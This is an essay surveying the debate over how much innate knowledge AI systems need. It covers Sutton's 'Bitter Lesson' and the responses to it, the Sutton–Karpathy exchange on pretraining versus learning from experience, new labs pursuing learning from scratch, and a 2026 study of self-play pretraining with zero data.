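- causality
- translational invariance, which means treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears
- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

Chalmers pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. He didn't suggest any others.

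Marcus later reminded readers that LeCun had himself recommended built-in knowledge in 1989, and that his most famous technique, convolution, builds in translational invariance.

LeCun could have been right in both 1989 and 2017. In 1989 he had only a few thousand images, and built-in knowledge makes up for scarce data. His 2017 claim was about what built-in knowledge a learner could do without, given enough data. Transformers have learned to recognise pictures without built-in translational invariance, which supports that claim. Networks trained on video have also picked up some knowledge of objects. Causality and the weighing of costs are harder to judge, because language models handle both to some extent but learned from people who already could.

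Marcus wasn't sure of his list either. He later thought he should have included time, and perhaps other people's intentions, and he acknowledged that nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that helps most across many tasks. Few researchers had considered the matter, so a poll of AI researchers in 2017 would mostly have collected first reactions. When Chalmers searched Google for "nativism AI" that September, he got a "did you mean" message.

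### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for building less knowledge into AI systems comes from Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use more computing power win in the end. He named two such methods, search and learning, and gave four main examples. The table lists these examples, but its last column does not come from Sutton.

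| Field | What lost | What won | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs built on human understanding of the game | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 | The rules and a hand-built way to score positions |
| Go | Attempts to use human knowledge to avoid search | Search and self-play | The rules and the search method |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep networks | Recordings with transcripts |
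| Vision | Hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes | Deep networks | Convolution and labelled photographs |

Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build what they know into a program, which improves and then stops improving, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up computation instead. He concluded that designers should build in only methods of discovery and leave out ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents and symmetries. These exclusions cover much of Marcus's list.

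This argument depends on the falling price of computing. Suppose a team builds expert knowledge into its system, which improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would. If the price of computing halves every two years, a rival with the same budget but without the knowledge can match the team's current performance in under seven years. But the team can buy cheaper computing too, so it should stay ahead unless the knowledge makes the extra computing power harder to use. Sutton agreed that building in knowledge and using more computing power needn't conflict, but he thought they do in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and because built-in knowledge makes a method more complicated and harder to scale.

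Sutton's historical argument is decent but not strong. He chose four cases whose outcomes he already knew. They support replacing hand-written rules with search and learning, which falls short of learning from scratch. In speech and vision, the successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled. The 1997 chess program judged positions using thousands of hand-designed features, so it also depended on human knowledge.

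The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related point within a week in his reply, *A Better Lesson*. He thought human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing data. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted the pattern and asked which problems it holds for. His question matters here because success is easy to tell from failure in all four of Sutton's fields.

In *where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer geohot (2024) took Sutton's bitter lesson further than Sutton had. He had long held that self-driving software should contain no reference to traffic cones, since human DNA contains none and drivers learn about cones from experience. But evolution is also a search, so he asked why one should stop at DNA rather than evolve the driver, or life itself. One good reason to stop somewhere is the computation required, 10⁴¹ operations.

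### Silver and Sutton on experience

Language models fit Sutton's bitter lesson in that they improve with more computing power, but they violate it by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge. Since 2025, this has divided people who had all thought they were following Sutton.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that high-quality human data was running out, and that imitation alone probably couldn't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They wanted agents that learn over years instead of in short conversations, act in the world through more than text, and reason in ways that may differ from human thought. Above all, they wanted rewards to come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, an expert who grades a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already appreciate, but someone who eats the cake can report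 that a strange recipe worked.

They also worried about inherited mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and would have needed experiments to get any further. The example is good, but it shows only that inherited ideas need testing. An agent could start with them and then test them.

Silver and Sutton didn't call for learning from scratch. One of their main examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They suggested that a little human data could support a lot of learning from experience.

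### Sutton against Karpathy

Sutton went further that September. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him the usual defence of language models, that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. (DeepSeek's R1-Zero worked this way.) Sutton disagreed, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a model trained to imitate has no goal and so no standard of truth. He said such a model learns what a person would say, not what would happen.

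This objection is stronger against pretraining alone than against what Patel proposed. Once a proof checker or a set of tests supplies rewards, the model has a standard for its guesses, and R1-Zero's guesses were very useful by that standard. Sutton conceded that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

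Sutton also argued that squirrels learn without going to school and babies learn to move their eyes without being shown how. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be nearly all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered copying a small addition to trial and error. Perhaps it is small, but general reasoning might depend on it, since squirrels do little general reasoning.

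Sutton also told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when networks do generalise, it is because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that did. That's a little too strong, since networks with random weights are already biased towards simple rules. But to the extent that he's right, his point weakens his own side's case, because part of what a blank network seems to learn for itself comes from the people who chose its design.

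Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, answered within days. He agreed that language models aren't a pure case of the bitter lesson, since people shape every stage of their training, but he doubted that a pure case exists. The usual examples are AlphaZero and animals. He considers Go a harder version of tic-tac-toe, too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world. As for animals, a newborn zebra runs after its mother within an hour, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Evolution has already set up its brain, much as Zador argues.

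Karpathy wrote that engineers can't practically rerun evolution but do have the internet, and he called pretraining "our crappy evolution." He still wanted others to look for a purer method, and put his own uncertainty at a double-digit percentage.

Two weeks later, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution, limited to a small genome, must have supplied a way to learn. Karpathy largely agreed. He said that pretraining does two separate things, filling a model with facts and building circuits for solving problems. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core. Such a core would still come from human text, but it would at least show how little of that text is needed for reasoning.

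The most useful evidence in that interview is the failure of Universe, a project Karpathy worked on at OpenAI before large language models existed. It tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents mashed keys and clicked around, but they almost never earned a reward, so they learned almost nothing. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. Universe was only one project, run on the computers of its day, but Karpathy had wanted it to work, and it failed for the reason that theory would predict.

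Sutton has a stronger case when he says that deployed language models don't keep learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the reply that a whole system can keep learning even if its network doesn't. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, for example, does this by keeping notes in files. Whether such notes can replace years of weight updates is an open question.

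### Two companies, two kinds of experience

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round so far, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). It aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Huang and Lin, who work at the investor Sequoia, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this means no pretraining. This plan is much more radical than the one in Silver's essay with Sutton.

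Investors have used the evolutionary argument to explain their bet on machines learning general reasoning from scratch. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate, only agents acting in the world with survival as feedback. But evolution also had 10²⁵ neurons running at once for hundreds of millions of years.

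The company's $5.1 billion valuation is limited evidence of its chance of success, because investors could accept that price while expecting the company to fail. Suppose success would make the company worth $500 billion and failure would make it worthless. Ignoring the wait and later fundraising, the valuation would be fair if the chance of success were about 1%.

The hiring is slightly better evidence, because researchers who join give up other good jobs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. One is Junhyuk Oh, whose team found a reinforcement learning rule by automated search. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company also has a computing deal with Google Cloud for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

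FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) found no paper, benchmark score or demonstration from the company as of November 26. The company is less than a year into its research, so the lack of results isn't strong evidence against its approach.

Sutton's company, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, also aims to build agents that learn from experience. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* gives the company's target as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Oak Lab doesn't seem to have published results yet, but Sutton and colleagues published a related study in *Nature* in 2024. They trained ordinary networks on thousands of small image tasks in a row and found that they gradually lost the ability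 to learn new ones. A method called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values, prevented this. The method solves a problem for any lifelong learner, but a network that can keep learning won't necessarily learn to reason.

Silver and Sutton, former co-authors, now disagree about where experience should come from. Silver plans to begin in simulations and aim for recognisable scientific or technological discoveries, according to FutureSearch. Sutton and Javed think the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver and Sutton's essay supports Oak Lab's position, since it says that earlier agents never made the leap from closed simulations to open-ended reality. Simulations also reintroduce human knowledge, because someone has to decide what to simulate.

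### What surveys have asked

Surveys of researchers are of limited help in predicting which approaches will work. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers and theorists which approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level machine intelligence. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied, and respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 36% large datasets and 29% evolutionary algorithms. Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks trained on large datasets, rather than from cognitive science, the most popular choice.

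The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. It isn't clear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on language models, which was just becoming popular. Neither survey included a question about whether a machine could learn to reason without human data, and someone who doubts language models might doubt learning from scratch even more.

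### How the predictions have done

Marcus expected DeepMind's game programs to do worse with less built in. MuZero then did at least as well as AlphaZero without built-in game rules to use in planning, though it kept the tree search. He also thought language would probably need innate machinery to handle the tree structure of sentences. Language models manage without it, so he seems to have overestimated how much structure designers must write by hand. But these models still needed human text, so his mistakes don't show that a learner can do without human knowledge.

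Sutton told Patel that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start with human knowledge. So far this hasn't happened outside games and a few other narrow fields. The prediction in his essay with Silver that experience would matter more has held up better, since trial and error is now a standard part of training language models. But the essay also said that models trained in "human-centric" ways can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Claude, which was first trained on human text, went beyond it by solving the invariant subspace problem.

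Karpathy, on the other side, said in October 2025 that agents able to do an intern's work were about a decade away. By June 2026 he was writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His forecast already looks too slow, though software is only part of an intern's work.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is the one direct test so far of the from-scratch side's hopes. Its two networks start with random weights. The first writes programs in a minimal language, which a computer runs to produce strings of bytes. The second learns to predict each next byte. The first gets a higher reward when its output would push the second's weights strongly in the direction they have recently been moving. Strings the second already predicts well would hardly move its weights, and random noise would push them in no consistent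 direction, so the reward for either is low.

The researchers then tested the second network on English text, pictures, speech, melodies and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its error fell predictably as self-play used more computing power:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used, E is the error that would remain however much computing power was used, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computing power would remove about 21% of the error above E. The values of α were comparable to those for networks trained directly on natural data. A network trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly, so self-play contributed to the faster improvement.

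This is the best evidence yet that a network can learn something widely useful from computation alone, almost without human data. (The "almost" is needed because Cowsik and colleagues chose some training settings by checking performance on web text and DNA, and picked the reward after trying several.) But a network can improve at a similar rate without reaching a similar level. A network that has never seen English can pick up repeated patterns within a passage, but it can't have learned what the words mean. It could also become very good at predicting bytes without being able to plan.
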